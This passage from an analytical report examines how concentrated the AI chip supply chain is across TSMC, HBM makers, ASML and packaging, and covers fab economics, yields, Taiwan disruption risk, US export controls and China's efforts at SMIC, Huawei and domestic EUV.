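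These shares cover every kind of chip, including cheap ones made on processes that are decades old. TSMC's share is larger at the leading edge. In the third quarter of 2026, its 2 nm and 3 nm processes brought in 8 and 33 percent of its wafer revenue (张 2026, *台积电法说会*), or up to $19 billion given its total revenue of $46.7 billion. Samsung's foundry business earned about $3.5 billion from all its processes. Even if Samsung had earned all of that at the leading edge, TSMC's share would have been 80 to 85 percent. Intel also makes leading-edge chips, but mostly for its own products, so it is not in the foundry tables.

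High-bandwidth memory is the least concentrated layer, and its market shares change quickly. SK Hynix's share of revenue fell from 64 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 50 percent a year later, while Samsung's rose from 15 to 33 percent, according to 박's *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (2026). The three companies that make it also earned about 87 percent of the revenue from all working memory in the third quarter of 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026). Because the same companies choose which kind of memory to make, a shortage of one kind tends to spread to the others.

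Advanced packaging has no comparable table of shares, but Epoch AI describes TSMC as essentially in control of CoWoS packaging capacity. In chip design, each company's use of high-bandwidth memory is a rough measure of its share. NVIDIA's share of world consumption rose from about 45 percent in early 2024 to over 75 percent in late 2025, according to an Epoch AI chart. This measure overstates NVIDIA's lead somewhat if its chips carry more memory for their speed than its rivals' chips do. Chip design is also easier to enter than manufacturing. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own accelerators without owning a chip factory.

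### One company or one place

A company that dominates chipmaking can set prices and decide who gets supplied, while concentrating production in one place exposes every company there to the same earthquake, blockade or change of government.

High-bandwidth memory is more concentrated by place than by company. SK Hynix and Samsung compete with each other, but both are South Korean companies that make most of their memory in South Korea, and together they earn more than four-fifths of the revenue. A war in Korea would stop production at both. Advanced logic chips are concentrated in both ways, because most come from TSMC, which makes its newest chips in Taiwan. If TSMC moved half its production to Arizona, the world would depend less on Taiwan but just as much on TSMC.

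### Fixed costs and wafer prices

A leading-edge fab, or chip factory, costs over $20 billion. TSMC may build one in Brazos County, Texas, for $22.6 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Its $265 billion plan for Arizona covers 12 fabs and packaging plants, an average of about $22 billion each. Most of this money goes on machines that cost the same whether they are running or idle, so the cost per wafer depends heavily on how many wafers the company sells.

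The table below shows how strong this effect can be. It assumes that a company writes off a $22.6 billion fab over five years and that the fab can process 30,000 wafers a month. It also assumes that developing the process costs $3.6 billion a year at any volume, and that materials, labour and power add $4,000 per wafer. The price of the fab comes from a real plan, but the other figures are illustrative.

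| | One fab, half full | One fab, full | Five fabs, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per year | 180,000 | 360,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Fab cost per wafer | $25,100 | $12,600 | $12,600 |
| Development cost per wafer | $20,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Materials, labour and power | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total per wafer | $49,100 | $26,600 | $18,600 |

Press estimates put the price of a 2 nm wafer at about $30,000, according to The News International's *TSMC, Apple eye 1.4nm chips as costs surge ahead of 2028*. At that price, the company with a half-full fab loses $19,100 on every wafer, while the company with five full fabs earns $11,400. A newcomer usually starts with a half-full fab because customers hesitate to order chips made with an unproven process.

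TSMC's accounts show the same effect. Its operating expenses, mostly research, were NT$346 billion (about $11 billion) in 2025, or 9 percent of its revenue, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Samsung's foundry business had revenue of $12.6 billion that year, so matching TSMC's operating expenses would have taken 88 percent of that revenue. TSMC's capital budget for 2026 is nearly five times Samsung's 2025 foundry revenue.

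The large maker also owns older fabs that it has already paid for. Under the table's assumptions, a fab in its sixth year costs only $4,000 per wafer, plus any continuing development costs. TSMC still earned 38 percent of its wafer revenue from its 5 nm and 7 nm processes in the third quarter of 2026, and it is converting some 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips.

TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so nobody outside the industry knows them exactly. The News International gives an estimate of $45,000 per wafer for the 1.4 nm process, A14, but does not name a source. TSMC's accounts allow a rough check of the $30,000 estimate for 2 nm. The company shipped 15 million wafers in 2025 and took in $122.5 billion, an average of about $8,200 per wafer across all its processes, including packaging and other services. The 2 nm estimate is 3.7 times this average. At $30,000 per wafer, 2 nm revenue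 in the third quarter of 2026 would correspond to about 125,000 wafers, or some 40,000 a month. This is plausible for a process in its first year of production, but prices of $25,000 or $35,000 would also give plausible volumes.

If both estimates are right, A14 will raise the price of a wafer by 50 percent and chip density by only about 20 percent, so each transistor will cost about 25 percent more than at 2 nm. Customers would be paying for lower power and higher speed. AI companies can justify that more easily than phone makers, because logic is a tiny part of an accelerator's price and electricity is scarce. This helps TSMC keep funding new nodes even though they no longer make transistors cheaper.

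### Learning to make fewer defects

A fab's yield is the share of its chips that work. If defects land at random, the yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. New processes start with many defects. Engineers find the causes by inspecting and testing wafers, so a company that processes more wafers usually learns faster.

Suppose defect density falls by 20 percent each time a company doubles the total number of wafers it has made on a process. A company that has made ten times as many wafers as its rival has gone through 3.3 more doublings, so its defect density is a little under half its rival's. The next table compares the two companies at 0.10 and 0.21 defects per square centimetre. About 63 chips the size of the H100 fit on a wafer, and the last column assumes a wafer price of $30,000.

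| Defects per cm² | Yield, phone chip (100 mm²) | Yield, H100-sized chip (814 mm²) | Good H100-sized chips per wafer | Wafer cost per good chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 44% | 28 | $1,070 |
| 0.21 | 81% | 18% | 11 | $2,630 |

The less experienced company does almost as well on phone chips but gets only two-fifths as many good accelerator chips from each wafer. (Real yields are higher for both, because designers include spare units.) An accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so the buyer could afford the extra $1,560. The larger problem is that the less experienced company needs 2.4 times as many wafers, and therefore 2.4 times as many machines, to make the same number of accelerators.

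Differences in yield have influenced which companies win orders. Lahiri reports that Counterpoint considers better yields on Samsung's 2 nm process essential for winning more advanced orders. NVIDIA gave SK Hynix about two-thirds of its 2026 orders for HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and observers attributed this partly to high yields and stable quality, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026).

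A company with lower yields can sometimes catch up at the start of a new generation, when everyone has little experience with the new process. Samsung made its HBM4, a type of high-bandwidth memory, with a process one generation newer than the one its rivals used for their first versions. Good yields were harder to achieve, but the memory was faster, and Samsung's share of high-bandwidth memory then rose from 21 to 33 percent in one quarter. Samsung tried something similar in logic chips by introducing nanosheet transistors three years before TSMC, but it still lost market share.

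Experience matters even more in packaging, because a failed package wastes everything inside it. If the logic and memory in an accelerator cost $10,000 and 98 percent of packages work, the failures add about $200 to the cost of each good one. If 85 percent work, they add nearly $1,800. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) reports that TSMC's yield is above 98 percent for packages 5.5 times as large as the area a scanner can print in one exposure. Designers therefore have good reason to avoid an inexperienced packager even if it charges much less.

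### Designs that fit only one factory

A designer cannot simply send the same design to another chipmaker. Each chipmaker gives its customers design rules, which set the smallest allowed widths and spacings of the features in each layer. It also supplies mathematical models of its transistors, and the chipmaker or its partners provide ready-made logic cells and memory blocks. Engineers draw the whole layout to follow those rules and check it against them. To switch chipmakers, they must replace the cells, redo the layout, check the timing again, pay for a new set of masks and make test chips.

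According to TSMC, a customer needs about five years to understand a manufacturing process, try it with test chips and wait for the factory to prepare capacity. TSMC also makes it easy for customers to stay. For example, a chip designed for its A14 process can move to the slightly smaller A13 process without a new layout, because the two have compatible design rules.

Designers could depend less on one manufacturer by preparing each chip for two, but that would roughly double much of the layout work. Splitting their orders would also give each manufacturer less volume to learn from. Customers also need to trust their manufacturer, because they show it the details of products years before they go on sale. TSMC sells no chips of its own, whereas Samsung and Intel sell products that compete with those of some potential customers.

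### Machines that need every large buyer

The market for the most advanced machines is too small to support many sellers. At its latest quarterly rate, ASML sells only about 70 EUV systems a year. A rival that won a tenth of those orders would sell about seven machines a year, for about $1.9 billion at ASML's average price. That revenue would have to cover research, the rival's own suppliers of mirrors and light sources, and engineers to keep the machines running around the clock. Each chipmaker that bought from the rival would also have to requalify its process on an unfamiliar machine.

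Even ASML needs nearly all of the possible buyers. Five companies buy most EUV machines, and some experts had questioned whether enough of them would adopt the newer High-NA version to justify its development cost, according to The Business Times. Chipmakers choose their machines years before production starts, and the suppliers of resists, masks and measuring equipment must prepare for the same machines. Once all of them have prepared for one company's machine, chipmakers have little reason to choose a different one unless it is much better.

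ASML's monopoly does not explain TSMC's lead, however, because ASML wants to sell to every chipmaker that can legally buy. Samsung and Intel can have the same scanners as TSMC, and Intel was the first to use High-NA scanners in production. The chipmakers differ in how many good wafers they get from the machines and in how many customers have designed chips for their processes. A shortage of machines still favours the companies that already own them. ASML's standard EUV scanners are nearly sold out through 2027, so even a newcomer with money and a good process would have to wait.

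### TSMC's expansion

In October 2026 Wei said that TSMC had nearly 20 plants under way, more than ever before. They include the 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six fabs abroad. Besides more than doubling its 2 nm capacity in 2027, it is adding fabs for 3 nm, an older process:

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | 3 nm | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Third quarter of 2027 |
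| Tainan, another new fab | 3 nm | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 3 nm | 2028 |

TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches its target. According to NOWnews, Wei told investors that the company was making an exception for 3 nm because demand had exceeded its forecasts, and that it did not intend to leave business to others. The expansion probably strengthens TSMC's position, because unmet orders give rivals a chance to win its customers.

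About 70 percent of TSMC's new plants will be in Taiwan, so production will spread abroad only slowly. Arizona is also behind in technology. Its first fab has made 4 nm chips since late 2024, and its second will start making 3 nm chips nearly five years after TSMC did so in Taiwan. The full Arizona plan includes ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona* reports that TSMC has no timeline for spending the $265 billion. Until the packaging plants open, many accelerators with logic chips made in Arizona will be packaged in Taiwan.

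Fabs abroad cost more to run. TSMC expects them to reduce its gross margin, which was 66.4 percent in the third quarter, by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. Governments are covering part of the difference. TSMC received a record $5.1 billion in subsidies from the United States, Japan, Germany and China in the first nine months of 2026, according to UA.News' *TSMC отримала рекордні 5,1 млрд доларів субсидій*. TSMC is profitable enough to afford a 4-point loss of margin, so its slow expansion abroad seems to be due more to the time it takes to build factories and train engineers than to cost.

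### Who gets chips in a shortage

In a shortage, TSMC mostly keeps prices lower and chooses its customers, rather than raising prices until demand falls to match supply. Wei joked in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said his customers could not survive it. The makers of ordinary memory have let prices rise much further, and Wei said he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent. Memory has three large suppliers while leading-edge logic has one dominant supplier, so the number of competitors alone does not predict who charges more in a shortage.

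When price does not decide who gets wafers, TSMC has to judge which customers need them. Customers have an incentive to ask for too much. Wei said he believed each of them, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore checks whether its customers' customers have buildings, racks and electricity ready for the chips, and has sent staff to inspect data centres in the United States. It also considers whether a customer has its own factories, and works with customers to divide wafers between processors and accelerators.

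This system favours customers with large, predictable orders and long relationships with TSMC. NVIDIA can commit to several generations of chips and book capacity years ahead. A start-up with a better accelerator but no history of orders may get little capacity, however much its first customers would pay. Wei says that TSMC is open to newcomers and that AI has brought it many new customers, but he has not said how it treats them when capacity runs out. Packaging capacity is still short enough to limit customers' growth, and in July Wei welcomed competing packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers.

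### What a disaster in Taiwan would cost

Earthquakes have so far had little effect on TSMC's output. The company estimated its losses from the January 2025 earthquake at about NT$5.3 billion (some $160 million), or about half a day's revenue. Its fabs are spread across several cities along some 250 kilometres of Taiwan's west coast, so a single earthquake is unlikely to stop them all for long.

A war or blockade could halt chip production in Taiwan. The island imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10 percent of its output, and that a blockade would cost about 5 percent. These estimates include lost trade and falling financial markets, so only part of the loss comes from missing chips. They also depend on untestable assumptions about how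 many countries would join in and how long the fighting would last.

A three-month stoppage in Taiwan in 2026 would delay about $80 billion worth of AI accelerators if all of them needed Taiwanese logic or packaging. This assumes that spending on AI chips grows about 1.7-fold from its 2025 level of $196 billion, which comes to roughly $28 billion a month. The logic wafers inside the delayed accelerators would have cost only about $3 billion. Buyers would lose far more than TSMC would, which is why governments subsidise plants that TSMC might not otherwise build.

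Existing accelerators would keep working. If 30 percent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, as Epoch AI's GATE model assumes, about a third would remain after three years without new chips. That would be a severe setback for companies used to 2.5-fold annual growth. New factories elsewhere would need at least about three years to reach full production. TSMC's Arizona fabs, Samsung and Intel could supply some chips in the meantime, but the surviving factories would also have to make chips for phones, cars and armies.

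### A point of control

The same narrow supply chain makes it practical to control AI compute. A government that wants to limit who can train large AI models would struggle to monitor every researcher or copy of a program, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few factories make. A rule that binds those factories or their suppliers reaches nearly every new accelerator in the world.

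How soon such a rule takes effect depends on the layer:

| Layer | Companies to bind | When buyers feel it |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | 1 | After years, since existing machines keep printing |
| Leading-edge logic | 1 to 3 | After months, as wafers already in production run out |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | After months, or later if buyers have stockpiled |
| Finished accelerators | A few designers, but many resellers | At once for official sales |

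American restrictions cut off Chinese buyers from high-bandwidth memory around the end of 2024, which was possible because there were only three significant producers. But the buyers had time to stock up first. In the last quarter of 2024, the share of world supply that Epoch AI could not attribute to the four big American chip designers rose to about 38 percent, which fits reports of Chinese stockpiling before the deadline.

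Control also weakens after chips leave the factory. A few factories are easy to watch, but each chip they make can be resold. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's advanced chips had been smuggled to China, according to AP.

No single government controls the whole chip supply chain. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and the two largest makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. The United States has leverage over all of them because they depend on American technology, customers or military protection, but it needs their governments' cooperation to enforce a rule for long. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If training algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer can match this year's largest training run with a third of the chips next year and a ninth the year after.

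## Whether nearing the limits will spread chip production or concentrate it

Governments can control AI chips at the factory only while few companies own factories that can make them. Two arguments about the physical limits lead to opposite predictions about how many companies will own such factories.

### Two opposed predictions

The case for concentration starts from cost. Each node costs more to develop and equip than the one before, and it now gives customers a smaller improvement. Customers pay a smaller premium over the older node for a smaller improvement, so a chipmaker has to sell more wafers to recover its costs, and fewer companies can sell that many. Dropping out also tends to be permanent, because engineers leave and customers redraw their designs for another company's process. GlobalFoundries, which had taken over AMD's factories, stopped work on its 7 nm process in August 2018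 and has not returned to the leading edge. AMD moved its newest processors to TSMC.

Chip production may spread as the limits approach, because followers can catch up when the leader slows. The Splitting Infinity blog post *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* argues that almost any country can get chip technology that is about ten years old, since the trade secrets have leaked, the machines are for sale and engineers from that era are for hire. If chips stopped improving, everyone would reach the state of the art in about a decade, and competition would push prices down. Owners would also keep their hardware for decades, which would shrink the market that pays for TSMC's fabs. The post is tentative about these conclusions and suggests that progress may last another 30 years.

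The two arguments apply to different periods. While progress continues slowly, a follower has to keep paying for new nodes, so cost puts it at a disadvantage. After progress stops, it has to pay only once. Imec's roadmap runs to 2038, so the second period is probably more than a decade away.

### How many companies make leading-edge logic

The counts for the older nodes in this table are approximate, because some companies shared processes or made only small volumes.

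| Node | First production | Companies that made logic on it |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | About 2001 | About 25 |
| 65 nm | About 2006 | About 15 |
| 32 and 28 nm | About 2010 | About 10 |
| 16 and 14 nm | 2014 | 6 (Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, later UMC and SMIC) |
| 7 nm class | 2018 | 4 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel, later SMIC) |
| 2 nm class | 2025 | 3 (TSMC, Samsung, Intel) |

Rising costs can explain most of the decline in the number of leading-edge chipmakers, but shrinking gains can't, because most companies dropped out before 2015, when each node still roughly doubled density. Three makers have remained since GlobalFoundries quit, even though the gains per node are now the smallest ever. If the limits themselves were driving companies out, Samsung or Intel should have dropped out by now, after four or five nodes with poor gains.

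The three companies are also very unequal, since TSMC earns at least 80 percent of the revenue from making leading-edge chips for other companies. Samsung and Intel can afford to stay in that business partly because Samsung also profits from memory chips and Intel sells its own processors.

### What a lead of two nodes is worth

TSMC's step from N2P to A14 cuts power use by 23 percent and raises density by 25 percent. A chipmaker two such steps behind uses about 1.7 times (1/0.77²) the energy per operation and needs about 1.6 times (1.25²) the chip area for the same circuit. The computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, or 1.7-fold in about seven months.

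TSMC takes four to six years to advance two nodes. A country whose chipmakers were that far behind could reach the same computing power about seven months after the leader, if its purchases grew as fast as the leader's and it could find 1.7 times as much electricity. The extra electricity needed to match a 700-watt chip would cost about $1,700 over four years, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the extra silicon would add about 2 percent to an accelerator's price.

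Under Dennard scaling, advancing two nodes halved every dimension of a transistor and cut its switching energy to an eighth. That factor of 8 has since fallen to 1.7, which is the best evidence that production will spread, because customers now lose much less by buying from the second-best maker.

Seven months is too low an estimate for a chipmaker with other handicaps. The next table adds some of them. Its last two rows compare the best process of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, with the 2 nm generation. The energy figure compounds TSMC's advertised savings of about 30 percent from 7 to 5 nm, a third from 5 to 3 nm and 30 percent from 3 to 2 nm.

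| Handicap | Factor | Equivalent growth in AI compute sold |
|---|---|---|
| Two future nodes, energy | 1.7 | 7 months |
| Two future nodes, chip area | 1.6 | 6 months |
| Two future nodes, chip area, and half the leader's yield | 3.1 | 15 months |
| SMIC's best process against 2 nm, chip area | 2 | 9 months |
| SMIC's best process against 2 nm, energy | 3 | 15 months |

The table leaves out memory, which can limit an accelerator however good its logic is. It also treats the lag as fixed, whereas a chipmaker without EUV machines falls further behind with each node it can't print. The delay in months holds only if the follower can make more chips to compensate, which it can't do if its factories are already full.

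### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Intel is the closest to TSMC in technology, and it was the first to put backside power and High-NA into production. Its main problem is a lack of outside customers. In a July 2025 filing, Intel warned that it might pause or abandon its next process, 14A, if it failed to win a significant outside customer. A month later the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Intel now offers design kits for stitching two High-NA exposures together to make large chips, but designers can avoid stitching by staying with TSMC.

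Samsung is the only company that makes leading-edge logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packages, yet its share of foundry revenue has halved since early 2023. Its largest known foundry contract, which Tesla signed in July 2025, is for $16.5 billion of AI chips made in Texas. The contract runs to the end of 2033, so it is worth about $2 billion a year, a sixth of Samsung's 2025 foundry revenue.

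Rapidus, IBM's Japanese licensee, is the only new entrant. It built a pilot line in Hokkaido and showed a working nanosheet transistor in July 2025, less than three years after its founding. A company that can buy EUV machines and IBM's help can evidently copy a leading-edge transistor, but making a profit from it is much harder. A fab like the one in the earlier cost example, when half full, loses $19,100 on each of its 180,000 wafers a year, or $3.4 billion. Japan has planned to provide about ¥2.9 trillion in support, nearly $20 billion, which would cover five or six years of such losses.

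A government can keep a chipmaker at the leading edge for a few billion dollars a year, far less than a war over Taiwan would cost. If production spreads among American allies in the next decade, subsidies will probably be the main cause.

### What SMIC can make without EUV

SMIC uses its best process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in the latest phones from Huawei, the Chinese company that also designs the Ascend AI accelerators. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a SemiAnalysis teardown of the chip, found that it has the same logic density as TSMC's N6, a process from 2020.

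SMIC prints with immersion DUV (deep-ultraviolet) scanners, the 193 nm machines that preceded EUV. One exposure can't print lines that repeat more often than about every 80 nm, but the fins in N+3 repeat every 32 nm. According to Ahmad and Wagner's reconstruction, SMIC prints lines that repeat every 128 nm and coats their sides with a thin film. When it removes the original lines, two walls remain for each one. Repeating the process gives four walls for each printed line, one every 32 nm. Every round adds deposition and etching steps that EUV would avoid.

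N+3's finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in Intel's 18A products, a difference that headlines emphasized. Wire spacing alone is a misleading comparison because density also depends on gate pitch (57 nm in N+3, 50 nm in 18A) and cell height. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* puts N+3 38 percent behind 18A in density. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) also places it well behind the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung introduced in 2020.

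The gap in finished products is larger. Apple's low-power processor core does 20 percent more integer work than Huawei's best core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the gap partly to Huawei's core designs, so SMIC's process accounts for only some of it.

SMIC shipped its first 7 nm-class chips about four years after TSMC, and SMIC's N+3 process followed TSMC's N6 by about five years. The lag has not shrunk, but it is about half the ten years that Splitting Infinity suggests for open technology, which is impressive for a company that can't buy the best machines.

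Yield and volume are harder to establish. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that nearly 40 percent of Huawei's newest Ascend chips worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) puts China's output of 7 nm-class chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a goal of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 of capacity by 2030. N+3 needs about twice the area of a 2 nm process for the same logic, so 100,000 N+3 wafers hold about as much logic as 50,000 wafers at 2 nm, before accounting for differences in yield. TSMC probably already makes about 40,000 wafers a month at 2 nm and will more than double its capacity in 2027.

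### Huawei's accelerators and their memory

Huawei plans to make up for the limits of SMIC's process by stacking one layer of logic on another, which it calls LogicFolding. According to TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough*, Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process in about five years, roughly three years after TSMC. But Huawei counts the transistors in all layers and divides by the area of the package. By that method, AMD's MI450X already reaches 460 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million, according to TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper*. Stacking two layers also uses twice as much silicon, and SMIC has little to spare.

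Huawei shipped 812,000 AI accelerators in China in 2025, a fifth of the market, while NVIDIA shipped 2.2 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei's shipments overstate what SMIC can produce, because TechInsights found in 2024 that TSMC had made the processor in at least some of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. TrendForce forecasts, according to Tom's Hardware, that Chinese designs will take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end accelerator sales in 2026, with shipments up 83 percent.

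This is a larger share of a smaller market. Chinese companies shipped about 1.6 million accelerators in 2025. An 83 percent increase gives 3 million, and if that is 90 percent of the total, the market falls from 4 million to about 3.3 million units, most of them slower than NVIDIA's. (The two sets of figures may define an accelerator differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain.)

Huawei says it can't meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. It has raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 percent, blaming a component shortage, Inc. Russia (2026) reports. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train their models on NVIDIA chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run them.

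High-bandwidth memory is probably the scarcest component. The United States has barred its sale to China since 2 December 2024, and no Chinese company makes it in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, has sent samples of HBM3E, the type in NVIDIA's B200, to several chip designers. Only 20 to 30 percent of its stacks work, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, so CXMT needs 2 to 3.5 times as many wafers per good stack. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous type. Huawei sells an accelerator with 112 gigabytes of its own high-bandwidth memory but won't say who makes it. Huawei's Ascend 970, due in 2028, will have 288 gigabytes, as much as NVIDIA's B300 had in 2025.

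CXMT has done far better in ordinary memory. It earned 9.5 percent of the world's revenue from working memory in the second quarter of 2026, ranking fourth behind the three giants, and its revenue in the first nine months was more than eight times that of a year earlier. The shortage that enriched its rivals is also funding its new fabs. This is the clearest example so far of production spreading at a time of slow progress, although buyers of this product will accept a slightly older process.

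### Chinese EUV machines

Engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The team includes former ASML employees and used parts from older ASML machines, according to a Reuters investigation that Jacobs summarises in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it has not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The mirrors are one of the hardest parts, and the Chinese ones are still less accurate than those Zeiss makes for ASML.

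In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source with 90 percent Chinese components and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. The source delivers 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. In its slides, ASML assumed 500 watts for 150 wafers an hour, so at the same dose 15 watts would allow roughly five. On a process with 20 EUV layers, a machine with this source would finish about 2,000 wafers a year.

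Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may be publicizing its progress to persuade Washington that US restrictions are pointless. He says China announced a 193 nm machine a few years ago, but he has not yet heard of it in mass production.

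ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001, but factories did not start selling chips made with EUV until 2019. Chinese engineers should need less time, because they know which approach works and some of them helped develop it. Even so, a machine that prints a few good chips in 2030 would be years away from running day and night in a factory.

China has a similar gap in older types of machine. It began making its own immersion DUV scanners in 2026 (Li, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026). Its target is five a year, compared with ASML's 130 (James, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, 2026). Chinese fabs use over 300 DUV machines from ASML (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026), which would take over 60 years to replace at that rate.

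### Export controls in late 2026

| Product | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Licences for the best chips. Washington allows NVIDIA's H200, but it brings in under 1 percent of the company's data-centre revenue |
| Accelerators that Chinese companies rent abroad | Licences since 19 November 2026, above a size threshold |
| High-bandwidth memory | No sales to China since December 2024 |
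| EUV machines | No sales to China |
| Immersion DUV machines | Some sales continue, and ASML may service machines already in China |

The US tightened its chip export controls on China every year from October 2022 until December 2024, when it added 24 types of chipmaking machine, three software tools and high-bandwidth memory, according to Capacity Media's *US tightens chip export controls to China hitting manufacturing equipment*. The next major change was the Commerce Department's November 2026 rule, which mainly concerns chips and the data centres that house them.

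That rule closes a gap through which Chinese companies could rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. An exporter now needs a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or only about 86 Rubin GPUs, which is little more than one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. The rule also requires licences for the best chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions.

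The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban sales of immersion DUV scanners to anyone in China and the servicing of machines at SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before Washington applied its own to their companies. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the servicing ban matters because American toolmakers already can't maintain machines in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can.

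### Whether the controls slow China or speed it up

Critics of the controls say they created the demand that now pays for China's chip industry. Before 2020, Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers and had little reason to help SMIC, but now it has no alternative. SMIC's profit rose 123 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and Chinese industry observers told Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, that the shift to domestic chips has become irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. The source is a state newspaper, but Chinese buyers have taken few H200 chips since Washington allowed their sale, which gives the claim some support.

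SMIC's results are weaker evidence than they seem, because its co-chief executive attributed the strong quarter to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which do not need advanced processes. SMIC's revenue of $3.2 billion is also about a fifteenth of TSMC's.

Supporters of the controls can point to their effect on SMIC's process. SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government never allowed ASML to deliver it. With EUV machines, SMIC would almost certainly have a better process today and spend less on each wafer. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the rising price of Ascend chips and DeepSeek's continued use of NVIDIA chips for training suggest that China has less computing power than it would have bought without the controls.

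Much of the disagreement comes from treating the export controls as one policy. Banning chip sales to China gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while banning sales of chipmaking machines limits what they can make for it. Washington has done both, so China makes a larger share of the chips it uses but has fewer and worse chips overall. Banning the chips while selling the machines would help Chinese self-sufficiency most. Washington came fairly close to that from 2022 to 2024, when Chinese companies lost access to NVIDIA's best products but could still buy many DUV scanners.

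By the same reasoning, the MATCH Act would do more to slow SMIC than further rules on chips. Opponents argue that it could backfire by forcing Chinese fabs to buy Chinese machines, whose makers would gain orders and experience. That is a real drawback over ten or twenty years, but over the next five years, a Chinese industry that makes five scanners a year could not replace the machines or servicing the fabs would lose.

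### Where the point of control could move

Packaging becomes more important as chipmakers stack chips instead of shrinking them, but it is poorly suited to controls because the machines are cheaper than scanners and many companies, including several in China, already package chips. The November rule still covers packagers. They and the foundries need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless the US government has approved the designer or the designer comes from a listed country, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Israel is not on the list, so designers there need individual approval.

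Memory already constrains China at least as much as logic chips do. The constraint could loosen first for running AI models, since some Chinese accelerators replace high-bandwidth memory with the memory made for phones, or with ordinary memory bonded directly to the processor. Chips for training still need high-bandwidth memory.

A new kind of chip would do the most to change where chips are made. The stacked chip from SkyWater and the analogue in-memory circuits described earlier use processes far behind the leading edge, which dozens of companies can run without EUV. No chip of this kind is near the market, but if one matched NVIDIA's best, control over ASML and TSMC would lose most of its value, and China, with its many older fabs, would gain more than any other country.

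### What would show that production is spreading

| Observation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Samsung and Intel together earn over a third of leading-edge foundry revenue | TSMC earns at least 80 percent |
| Rapidus sells 2 nm chips in volume | Planned for about 2027 |
| SMIC's lag behind TSMC falls below four years | About five years |
| A Chinese EUV machine prints chips that a customer buys | Light, but no chips |
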